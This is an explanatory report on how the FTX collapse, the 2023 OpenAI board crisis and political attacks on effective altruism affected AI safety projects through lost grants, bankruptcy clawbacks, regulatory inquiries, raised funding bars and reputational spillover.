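# How scandals affect funded AI safety projects, and how funders can account for the risk

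## Who funds AI safety projects, and how one group's scandal reaches another

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Companies and governments pay for some of it. Much of the rest is funded by grants from a small group of philanthropic funders, several of which came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Organisations that share funders, staff and a public label also share a reputation to some degree, so after a scandal at one of them, another can lose donors, recruits, partners or access to officials. Deciding on a grant therefore involves considering both how other people's conduct could harm the project and how the project could harm other groups.

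### The projects

Most of the projects at issue do field-building, which means work that enlarges or supports a research field. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has a standing call for such work. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the call covers training and mentorship programmes, events, groups, coworking spaces, media, online infrastructure and career advising.

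MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, began as a side project of some students at Stanford. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 and a first cohort of five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. BlueDot Impact teaches online courses and is building a campus in San Francisco for more than 200 people. Much of the field publishes and argues on forums such as LessWrong and the EA Forum. Other projects include shared offices and event venues, student groups that introduce undergraduates to AI safety, and policy fellowships that place people with technical training in government offices and think tanks.

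All of these depend on other people's willingness to take part. A fellowship has little left to offer if no government office will host its fellows, whereas a research team with a bad reputation can still run its experiments, at least for a while.

### The funders

Coefficient Giving, which called itself Open Philanthropy until November 2025, makes grants and advises donors. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through the foundation, which has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient's staff find and investigate grants, but the foundation can overrule them. When Good Ventures announced that it was leaving several sub-causes, together less than 5% of its annual giving, it said that it had made the decision itself,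 not Open Philanthropy's staff.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) started in 2019 and distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Part-time evaluators assess the applications. Twelve took part in 2025, three of them anonymously, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share of that year's money at 86%. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder in 2026.

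The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which started in 2017 inside the Centre for Effective Altruism, made smaller and riskier grants, often to individuals. It closed in August 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund took its place. Manifund, founded in 2023, is a website where projects post proposals in public and "regrantors", people with a budget to spend at their own discretion, can fund them within days. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 such grants, worth $5.1 million, from 22 regrantors. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on the fortune of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and ended when the exchange collapsed that November. It committed about $132 million in roughly four months, including some $20 million to AI.

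The table shows how much each funder gave or expects to give. The figures come from Manifund, and many are best guesses from public information. Some money appears in two rows because funders also give to one another.

| Funder | Main source of money | 2025 ($m) | Expected 2026 ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Good Ventures | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
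| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn; Moskovitz from 2026 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 45 |
| Manifund | Donors on its platform | 6 | 8 |
| LTFF, then Transformative AI Fund | Individual donors | 1.2 | 4 |
| Six others | Various | 55 | 281 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

On these numbers, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the listed money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Neither percentage is exact. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a narrower total of $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, up from $168 million the year before, which would make the 2025 share 69%. Much of the fall to 54% comes from counting the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by November 2026.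 Without the foundation, Coefficient's 2026 share is 62%. Moskovitz also put $29 million into SFF's main 2026 round and pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which several donors use the same evaluators. Two apparent alternatives to Coefficient therefore also depend partly on his money.

In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) judges whether funding is too concentrated by asking if anyone else could become a grantee's majority funder should the main one withdraw. Often nobody could, according to Lewars, although a public database described in *Announcing Trace* lists over 700 funders and more than 1,800 recipients since 2003. Lewars calls a single dominant funder "a single point of failure" because the field then depends on that funder continuing to judge well and avoid scandal. Lewars runs an advisory firm for donors and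 declares the conflict of interest, but Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder, largely agrees. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges its "concentrated share" of the money and reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any one source.

Money and people also pass between these organisations. BlueDot received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025, has since made more than 1,200 grants itself, and in September 2026 took over Coefficient's programme for people changing careers. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz evaluated applications for SFF in 2025 and for Lightcone Commons in 2026. Oliver Habryka, who started Lightcone Commons, was also a manager of the LTFF. When the LTFF's managers routed most of its remaining money through Habryka's new scheme, a commenter under *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*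 pointed out that in such a small field many recipients would be friends and former colleagues of the people giving the money. The commenter thought this was inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it. Because of these ties, when one organisation is in trouble, people at the others usually know those involved.

### Three overlapping groups

Outsiders often treat EA, the rationality community and AI safety as one thing. EA began with charity. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Respondents to the movement's early surveys favored global health and poverty by a wide margin. AI has become a higher priority since then, and according to *EA Survey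 2024 Cause Prioritization*, AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes to have gained priority among respondents since 2022.

Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP that it "would be false to say EA is AI safety" and that global health has received much more money for many years (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). That gap may be closing. In July 2026, Coefficient announced $1 billion for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities (*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, 2026). Coefficient expects to commit about as much to AI safety over the year.

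The rationality community grew up around LessWrong, a forum about clear reasoning where people began discussing the dangers of AI early. Members don't have to donate anything. According to Longterm Wiki, 31% of respondents to a 2014 EA survey had first heard of EA through LessWrong, though the site is compiled by machine and so is a weak source.

AI safety employs company researchers, civil servants and academics with no tie to either community. Some funders have no tie either, such as Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, which funds AI safety as a branch of academic science. Other people had ties and now play them down, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom AFP counts as a key figure in EA's early days. A project's exposure depends less on what its staff believe than on what outsiders think they believe.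 A grant in Coefficient's public database or a founder's old forum posts may be enough for outsiders to link a project to one of the communities.

### What reputational spillover is

Reputational spillover is harm to an organisation's standing caused by the conduct of an associated organisation or person. Hua, Wu and Niu (2026) study it under the name spillover crises in *No organization is an island*. Laufer, writing about companies and their customers, calls it crisis contagion and names four shared traits that make it more likely: country of origin, industry, type of organisation and positioning strategy (roughly, how organisations present themselves to the public). Two American field-building nonprofits with the same funder will often share all four.

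Reputational spillover is distinct from lost grant income, though the two are easily confused. When a funder fails or changes its mind, its grantees lose money whether or not anyone thinks worse of them. Good Ventures, for example, dropped some grantees without any scandal and told them the decision did not reflect the value of their work. Grantees of the FTX Future Fund faced both lost income and reputational damage by association in the same week. An estimate that combines the two will overstate the effect of reputation.

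Legal liability is separate from reputational damage. After a bankruptcy, the estate may attempt a clawback, a demand that a recipient return money paid out before the bankruptcy, even if nobody believes the recipient behaved badly. *Closing the LTFF*, written by a fund manager, separates legal from reputational problems in explaining why the fund had become hard to run. It says that some of the most exciting grants were legally complex because they went to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to policy, while others "created reputational risks for CEA [the Centre for Effective Altruism] and EA".

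People may also reject a project because they disagree with its ideas. An official who considers talk of AI catastrophe a fantasy will decline a meeting regardless of what a cryptocurrency founder did. The scandal caused the refusal only if the official would have agreed to meet had the founder behaved well. That is hard to determine in practice, because people who already dislike an idea will readily cite a scandal as their reason.

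### The channels

After a scandal, a donor to one EA-linked group may stop giving to all of them, and a wealthy new donor may choose a cause with a better reputation. If so, EA-linked charities would have fewer first-time donors and more lapsed donors than similar charities with no link to EA. For a project that gets most of its budget from one foundation, that foundation's opinion matters more than those of other donors.

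MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants, so it would still fill every place if a scandal moderately reduced applications. The harm to recruitment would show in the number and quality of applicants, and in the share of offers that people turn down.

*Event hosts and partners.* A university that lends a lecture hall, or a think tank that co-signs a report, publicly associates itself with the project. After a scandal, cancelled bookings and withdrawn co-sponsors would be visible, but the only trace of many refusals is an unanswered e-mail.

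Coefficient Giving argues that a group's funding sources affect its influence in policy work, so right-of-centre groups, for instance, benefit from identifiably right-of-centre funders. If so, grantees will lose access to officials when their funder's name becomes a liability. The signs would be fewer meetings, fewer invitations to testify and fewer citations in official documents, probably with a sharp difference between political parties.

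A scandal can also hurt staff morale. People who took a pay cut to do good may be ashamed of their association with EA, or tired of defending it. Resignation rates, staff surveys and the number of employees who remove EA from their public profiles would reflect this.

A charity commission, tax authority or prosecutor may open an inquiry into an organisation because of its associations. This is close to legal liability, and it counts as spillover only if the association prompted the inquiry, rather than evidence about the organisation itself. Affected organisations would face more inquiries, more document requests and higher legal fees than comparable charities.

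### Three kinds of trigger

Evidence about one kind of scandal carries over poorly to another, so it helps to sort them by what set them off.

One kind of scandal is wrongdoing by an associate, and the fraud at FTX is a clear example. A jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been the best-known donor in EA. In such cases, people usually come to agree on the facts and then argue about who else deserves blame. *Goofus or Gallant?*, a theoretical chapter on corporate misconduct, proposes that harm spreads when observers see a systemic problem that other organisations share, and that the others can gain when observers blame only the perpetrator. On that theory, the harm to the rest of EA depended largely on whether people blamed the fraud on one dishonest businessman or on a movement whose ideas had encouraged his dishonesty.

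A disputed decision by an associate is different, because people may never agree whether it was right. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, some of whose members had ties to EA, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Observers still disagree about the dismissal. The effect on an associated project depends on its audience. The same decision may put off investors and start-up founders but leave the project's reputation unharmed, or even improve it, among people who distrust OpenAI.

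Opponents can attack a label even when nobody who carries it has done anything new. In September 2026 officials of the Trump administration attacked EA by name, and the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Nolan and Forlini describe the attacks as a way for opponents of regulation to discredit worry about AI before it turns into law. Research on companies gives some reason to think that good conduct is a weak defence against such attacks. *How Inductive and Deductive Generalization Shape the Guilt-by-Association Phenomenon Among Firms* hypothesizes that an innocent firm suffers more from another firm's misconduct if it is under a negative stereotype, however little the two firms resemble each other. A funder can lower the odds of being close to a fraud by examining prospective partners' accounts and governance, but these checks don't affect whether a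 politician finds the label a useful target. The funder can still consider how visibly the project uses the label.

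## What the FTX collapse cost AI safety projects: lost grants, legal claims and standing

When FTX failed in November 2022, AI safety projects lost mostly money. The FTX Future Fund never paid some of the grants it had promised, and the bankruptcy estate later demanded the return of several it had paid. Recipients then spent more money on lawyers and lost months of their managers' time. People also thought worse of organisations connected with Sam Bankman-Fried, which is the only one of these harms that counts as reputational spillover.

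### The collapse

The Future Fund's staff resigned in an open letter on 10 November 2022, Fortune (2022) reported. The five people who resigned included William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. They expected that there would be "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". FTX and its affiliates filed for bankruptcy the next day.

The fund had no endowment. According to a Deccan Herald report from the days after the collapse, Bankman-Fried had told the *New York Times* a month before it that the giving was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing", because too little of the fortune was in cash. The board of the parent body, the FTX Foundation, offered little independent oversight because its members were Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's hedge fund Alameda Research, and two FTX executives. Anyone assessing the fund in 2022 could have read those names on the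 foundation's website.

### What the fund had granted to AI safety

The best public count of the FTX Future Fund's grants is its own, which runs to June 2022 (FTX Future Fund, 2022). AI accounted for 76 of the 262 grants and investments and $20 million of the $132 million total. The fund's more than 100 regrantors made 60 of the AI grants, worth $11 million, and an open call produced 15 more, worth $5 million. Staff found the last one, worth roughly $4 million, themselves.

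The largest named AI grant was $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit that was building a research assistant called Elicit. Cornell University received $1.5 million for the mathematician Lionel Levine and colleagues to work on alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Up to $490,000 went to ML Safety Scholars, a summer course for up to 100 students, and up to $250,000 went to AI Impacts to repeat a survey of AI researchers. AI Safety Camp received $290,000 towards its two directors' salaries and its in-person camp. More than 20 smaller grants, of $3,000 to $20,000, paid for university students to spend a summer on research, mainly in AI safety.

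More of the field depended on the fund than the $20 million suggests. The fund listed $34 million in grants under effective altruism, including $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose conferences and student groups also bring people into AI safety. Some money also came later. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, received about $4 million from FTX in 2022, and most of the transfers to it listed by the bankruptcy estate date from July or after.

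### Money that never came

It is unclear how much of the promised AI money went unpaid. In October 2022 the FTX Foundation said it had given away $140 million, $90 million of it through the Future Fund. That $90 million is $42 million less than the fund had counted in grants and investments by June, which suggests that a good deal was still unpaid. The Deccan Herald reported that even the $90 million might include instalments due in later years. The news organisation ProPublica had received only a third of a $5 million grant from another of Bankman-Fried's charities.

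Projects also lost money that nobody had yet promised them. The fund had set aside more than $100 million for regrantors to spend by the autumn, and they had used $31 million of it by mid-June. Its staff expected to grant about $25 million more soon. No applicant could claim this money in court, but some had planned around it. Lightcone Infrastructure wrote in a late 2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, that FTX "encouraged us to expand aggressively". Lightcone finished buying a hotel in Berkeley, which it was turning into a campus, one week before the bankruptcy.

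Had FTX lost its money honestly, the grants would have stopped just the same.

### Why a charity may have to repay a grant it has spent

Gifts a company makes before going bankrupt leave less money for its creditors. American bankruptcy law therefore allows the estate to cancel some transfers made in the two years before the filing, and state laws often reach back further. The two main grounds are that the company made the transfer with "actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors, and that it was insolvent at the time and got less than reasonably equivalent value in return. Both tests concern the donor, so the estate does not have to prove that the charity knew or suspected anything.

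Good faith is only a defence, and a weak one for a charity. A recipient who acted honestly can keep the money to the extent that it gave the bankrupt company something of value in return. A caterer who served lunch at FTX's offices has this defence, but a charity that spent an FTX grant on teaching students gave the value to the students, not to FTX. The charity may still owe the full amount, even if it did exactly what it promised and has nothing left.

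Congress passed a partial exemption for charities in 1998, but it covers only gifts from individuals, and FTX's money came from companies. Lightcone's chief executive, Oliver Habryka, thought that extending the exemption to companies and foundations would be a substantial improvement. A commenter on the EA Forum pointed out in reply that this would not have helped in a case like Lightcone's, because the exemption doesn't apply when the donor intended to defraud creditors. The commenter was also wary of protecting charities much more than the law does now, because if gifts were safe after only a few months, the owner of a failing business could give its remaining cash to favourite causes and leave the creditors with nothing. Habryka considered the law "kind of broken" and said that several judges who had ruled against nonprofits had called for reform.

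The commenter seems right about who should bear the loss, at least where the charity still has the money. FTX's customers got nothing from the grants, while the charities got at least some of the work they wanted. The fair outcome is less clear when the charity has spent everything and can repay only with new donors' money.

### The claims and how they ended

The table lists the main claims against organisations that fund or support AI safety work.

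| Recipient | FTX money at issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures US | $22.5m from 2022 and about $2.7m from 2018–19 | Repaid the 2022 money in full; the estate gave up the rest |
| Effective Ventures UK | $4.2m from 2022 | Repaid in full |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $4m in grants and a $1m escrow deposit | Settled for $1.7m by late 2024 |
| Manifold Markets and Manifund | $508,000, raised to at least $1,508,000 | Unresolved in September 2026 |

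Effective Ventures was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and other EA projects before it began to break up. The two charities paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. According to comments on a post by Habryka that go through the American charity's court filing, most of its FTX money was for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. About $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high school students, and about $750,000 was for the LTFF.

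The projects did not have to pay for the settlements. Effective Ventures said it had already secured the funds and would not use new donations or non-FTX money given to particular projects. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying. If so, the main effect on AI safety was indirect, because the field's largest funder had less left for new grants.

Lightcone had no such backer at first. By the time FTX failed, Lightcone had spent almost all of its grants on offices, LessWrong and a related forum for AI researchers, and it was in the red until the third quarter of 2023. It offered the FTX estate roughly $700,000, or 17.5 cents on the dollar, which Habryka described as a large fraction of Lightcone's assets and cash reserves. The estate rejected the offer without a counter-offer and sued. Its complaint also included a $1 million deposit that FTX had put down for the hotel purchase. According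 to Habryka, that money had never belonged to Lightcone and was still with the escrow company, which could not reach anyone at FTX to take it back.

Lightcone Infrastructure and the FTX estate settled for $1.7 million. Legal fees added about $600,000, or 15% of what FTX had given, bringing Lightcone's total to about $2.3 million, more than three times its original offer. The estate gained about $1 million by refusing that offer, before its own legal costs. These figures come from Lightcone's own appeal for donations.

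Jaan Tallinn and the parent organisation of SFF provided the $1.7 million as an advance on future grants. Tallinn expects to pay only half of what SFF's evaluators recommend for Lightcone Infrastructure until the withheld money totals $1.29 million. The arrangement was still in force in December 2025, three years after the bankruptcy, and SFF was matching donations to Lightcone at 12.5% instead of 25%. An analyst who saw only the halved support might well mistake it for a loss of confidence.

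The dispute with Manifund, the site where projects post proposals for funding, has lasted longest. It began with a $500,000 grant that the Future Fund made in 2022 to Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, to set up the charitable arm that became Manifund. Piancey (2026), in *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*, reports that the FTX estate sued Manifold for $508,000 in 2024. In July 2025 it added the charity as a defendant and raised the claim to at least $1,508,000. The Future Fund had also invested $1 million in Manifold Markets, which may explain the increase. For donors, the suit means an organisation they use to pass money to others could itself owe $1.5 million.

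Most small recipients were probably safe from being sued. In the filing on the American charity's settlement, the estate's lawyers wrote that it would be uneconomical to sue the many smaller groups to which Effective Ventures had passed on FTX money, and that some of those groups might have further defences. A commenter under Habryka's post warned against reading much into the remark about defences, because lawyers often say such things when they want a judge to approve a deal. The point about cost is more convincing. If fighting one suit cost Lightcone about $600,000, suing a student for $5,000 would not be worth the expense to any estate. People with small grants could still spend months worrying about a lawsuit.

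### Lawyers, managers and the charity regulator

Lightcone Infrastructure says the suit took up most of Habryka's energy for a year. Habryka had already spent several months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers, and recalled that all of them advised waiting before answering the estate's letters. Habryka followed the advice and later called it "kind of a mistake". Lightcone also put off new work. A separate nonprofit that Habryka had set up for future projects did nothing except open a bank account with $50 in it, and a plan for a research institute had to wait because nobody wanted to start one inside an organisation that FTX was suing.

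Effective Ventures, a British charity, also faced a regulatory inquiry. It reported the collapse to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, on 19 November 2022. It still held £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money, about as much as it later repaid. One of its trustees was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The Commission opened a statutory inquiry a month after the report and closed it in May 2024.

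The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly". They set the FTX money aside, kept the two trustees with conflicts of interest out of decisions about it, and asked the National Crime Agency for clearance to deal with funds that might be the proceeds of crime. The Commission found no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

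The Commission was more critical of how the charity was run before the collapse. Until October 2022 new trustees did not have to disclose conflicts of interest, and the charity gave no formal training on the subject. It had financial procedures but did not follow or review them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. Two trustees also worked for a major donor, and the Commission wrote that it was unclear whom they were acting for at any given time. Effective Ventures (2024) said that the inquiry had "found no wrongdoing". That describes the result fairly but omits these weaknesses, which are more useful to a funder examining another charity.

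The Commission had direct reasons to investigate this charity, which held money from a suspected fraud and shared two trustees with the donor's foundation, so the inquiry was mostly not spillover. A charity with the same connections and ideas but no FTX money would have given the regulator much less to investigate. The inquiry widened after the trustees reported, in February 2023, a past safeguarding incident that involved a former trustee and predated that person's time on the board. The Commission also reviewed the charity's safeguarding policies and gave formal advice in January 2024.

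### Loss of standing

People in EA expected the scandal to hurt the movement's reputation. MacAskill wrote on the day of the bankruptcy filing, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed." Dustin Moskovitz wrote the next day that he did not yet know how to repair the damage. The Deccan Herald report estimated that the collapse might cost EA causes billions of dollars in future donations, but much of that would have been Bankman-Fried's own money, which was lost regardless of EA's reputation.

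Some of the lost standing shows in web traffic. Lightcone Infrastructure believes that the collapse reduced activity on practically every site close to EA, though less on LessWrong than on the EA Forum or the careers site 80,000 Hours. The effect is hard to find on LessWrong, where interest in AI outweighed any harm from the association. Many of the site's measures of activity peaked in 2023, the year after the scandal, when ChatGPT had made AI a popular subject, and in 2025 it had almost twice as many users as in earlier years.

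The clawbacks also caused some reputational damage. When the estate sued Lightcone, a forum user asked Habryka why Lightcone had not returned money that might have come from fraud. Piancey writes that the "optics" are poor when an EA charity withholds funds from creditors. A recipient with a reasonable legal defence may therefore choose to repay anyway. A commenter under Habryka's post thought it plausible that Effective Ventures had done this, but more likely that the charity had no defence for keeping the 2022 money.

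Lightcone settled for about 43 cents on the dollar. At the same rate, Effective Ventures would have paid about $11 million, some $15 million less than it did. This comparison is rough, and very little of the difference can safely be attributed to Effective Ventures protecting its reputation. Lightcone had almost nothing to pay with, which forces any creditor to accept less. Effective Ventures also avoided a long suit and got the estate to drop its claim to the older donations.

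### The funding bar, and how to read a refusal

The collapse also hurt projects that had never taken FTX money. Funders try to fund the best proposals first and stop when the next one no longer seems worth the money. The expected value per dollar at which they stop is their funding bar. Suppose two funders have $60 million and $40 million, and they agree on how to rank $150 million worth of proposals. Together they can fund the best $100 million. If the smaller funder disappears, its applicants turn to the larger one, which can fund only the best $60 million. Its bar rises, and it has to refuse proposals it would have accepted the year before, even though they are no worse and its opinion of the applicants hasn't changed.

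Some of the projects that lose funding in this example were already grantees of the surviving funder. They had only just qualified for grants, and their money now goes to stronger projects that used to depend on the other funder. A project can therefore lose its grant even if it had no connection to the scandal.

The LTFF could not have come close to replacing the Future Fund. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the LTFF recommended $13 million in grants, across all its causes, between January 2022 and April 2023. The Future Fund had committed about one and a half times that amount to AI alone in about four months. It is harder to establish how far each surviving funder raised its bar. The LTFF accepted 37% of all applications over those sixteen months, but that figure combines ten months before the collapse with nearly six after it, so it can't show whether the acceptance rate changed.

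Comparing a project's income in 2023 with its income in mid-2022 overstates the harm from the collapse, because part of the fall was a return to normal. The Future Fund existed only from February to November 2022, and money was unusually easy to get during those months.

A refusal from 2023 is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that an applicant's reputation had suffered. The funder may have raised its bar, worried that a new grant would end up with FTX's creditors (as it well might if the applicant was facing a claim), or wanted to keep its distance from anyone linked to Bankman-Fried. A short rejection email would read much the same in each case. Open Philanthropy, for instance, declined to give Lightcone money for a settlement, and Habryka does not say why.

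A refusal is more informative when the funder's own staff rate the project highly, because failure to meet the funding bar can't then explain it. Something close to this happened to Lightcone. Its three main funders before the collapse were the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF. Habryka estimated in 2024, "speaking extremely roughly", that two thirds of this support had gone and another sixth was going towards the FTX settlement, which left one sixth. On that estimate, three fifths of the loss came from the Future Fund's disappearance and the settlement, and had nothing to do with anyone's opinion of Lightcone.

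The other two fifths came from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Good Ventures, would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone. Lightcone attributes this to concern for Moskovitz's reputation, and says that most of Open Philanthropy's AI staff still thought LessWrong well worth funding. The restriction covered all rationality community building, whether or not a group had taken FTX money. Eli Rose, who had handled Lightcone's grants at Open Philanthropy, thought that LessWrong had done a lot of good. But in an account that Lightcone reprinted in 2025, Rose wrote that Good Ventures left the area before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to continue funding Lightcone, and that the decision could have gone either way.

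## The 2023 OpenAI board crisis and the blame placed on effective altruism

On 17 November 2023, a year after FTX went bankrupt, the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of the four directors responsible had strong ties to EA, and within days investors and journalists attributed the dismissal to EA ideology. Later testimony mostly suggests that the directors acted instead because they had stopped believing what Altman told them. OpenAI was not a main funder of AI safety groups, so any harm the crisis did to those groups would have been to their reputation.

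### From dismissal to return

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and owed its duty to humanity, not to investors. The only reason the board gave for dismissing Altman was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered it in doing its job (OpenAI, 2023). It gave no examples. The board also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman, and he quit in response. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

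The directors soon lost the staff's support. According to later testimony covered by The Mendocino Voice (2026), the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". On Sunday 19 November Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, replaced Murati. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman. Good Morning America reported that nearly all of OpenAI's 800 or so employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign. Employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal had derailed a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion.

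On 21 November, four days after dismissing Altman, OpenAI agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

### Which directors had ties to EA

Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) counted three directors with "deep ties" to EA and a fourth with sympathetic views. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* replied that only two of the four had deep ties.

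| Director | Main position | Ties to EA or its funders |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank | Formerly worked at Open Philanthropy, which funded CSET; on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Tasha McCauley | Scientist at RAND, a research organisation | On the boards of Effective Ventures and the Centre for the Governance of AI |
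| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook; on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | None beyond concern about AI risk |

Obsolete's count is better. None of the long-time EAs whom Obsolete asked regarded D'Angelo as one of them. Toner had been mentioned on the EA Forum 87 times, McCauley 24 times and D'Angelo never. Sutskever's worry about powerful AI is not enough to make him sympathetic to EA, since Alan Turing had the same worry long before EA existed. OpenAI had made the opposite mistake that September, when it told a journalist that "none of our board members are effective altruists".

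Toner and McCauley could not have dismissed Altman on their own. The board had six members, including Altman and Brockman, so a majority to dismiss him required the other four.

### How EA got the blame

Commentators blamed EA before they knew the board's reasons. On the Monday after the dismissal, Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, compared OpenAI with FTX, another start-up with a founder called Sam and a link to EA. Roberts admitted that it was hard to know how much EA had contributed, but thought it "a safe bet" that the affair would make the movement less popular. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. "Decel" is an insult for people who want to slow AI down. It comes from effective accelerationists, who want faster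 development. Robison (2023) described them as the camp opposed to the "doomers".

Others blamed effective altruism more directly. Vinod Khosla, the first venture investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication" (Khosla, in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*). Khosla had a stake in the company, and a week earlier he had told a conference that people "get hung up on structure". The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI* suggested that the directors' concern about AI safety might be the real explanation for the crisis, and traced that concern to EA's influence in Silicon Valley.

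Farrell (2023), in *What OpenAI shares with Scientology*, took the reporting to mean that "it was God, not Sex" that had brought Altman down, and quoted a *New York Times* description of Toner's and McCauley's ties to EA and the rationality community. Those ties were real, but they are weak evidence of why the two directors acted. By 24 November, McMillan and Seetharaman (2023) had presented the crisis in the *Wall Street Journal* as a sign of EA's influence on AI companies.

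Part of Semafor's criticism was that people in EA were too cut off from practical expertise to manage a boardroom fight. That fits how badly the dismissal went, but it can't be the whole explanation, because D'Angelo and Sutskever had both co-founded companies worth billions.

### What the directors and other witnesses said later

Toner (2023) denied the ideological motive when she resigned at the end of November, writing that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" and that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company. In December she told the *Wall Street Journal* that the problem had been a lack of trust, not AI safety, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. She gave examples in a podcast interview the following May, saying that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released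 (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*) and that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund.

Toner had an obvious interest in this account, but a review commissioned by a committee of OpenAI's new board after Altman's return largely supported it. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. A company that sells AI products would welcome that finding, and OpenAI released only the summary. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

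Most of the participants later testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever described sending the three independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The directors had asked for the memo, and Sutskever thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever thought Altman should go, and had been considering his removal for at least a year while waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The main written case against Altman therefore came from OpenAI's chief scientist, with material from its chief technology officer.

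The case was not careful, because Sutskever had not checked Murati's reports with the other people they concerned. He testified that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also called the process rushed, which he attributed to the board's inexperience.

Witnesses at the trial in May 2026 gave similar accounts. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). McCauley listed resistance to oversight, lies and the concerns of senior leaders. Murati described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).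 The jury rejected Musk's case because the time limit for bringing it had passed, and PC Gamer noted that neither judge nor jury had ruled on the substance of his allegations. The trial therefore did not settle the dispute over Altman's honesty.

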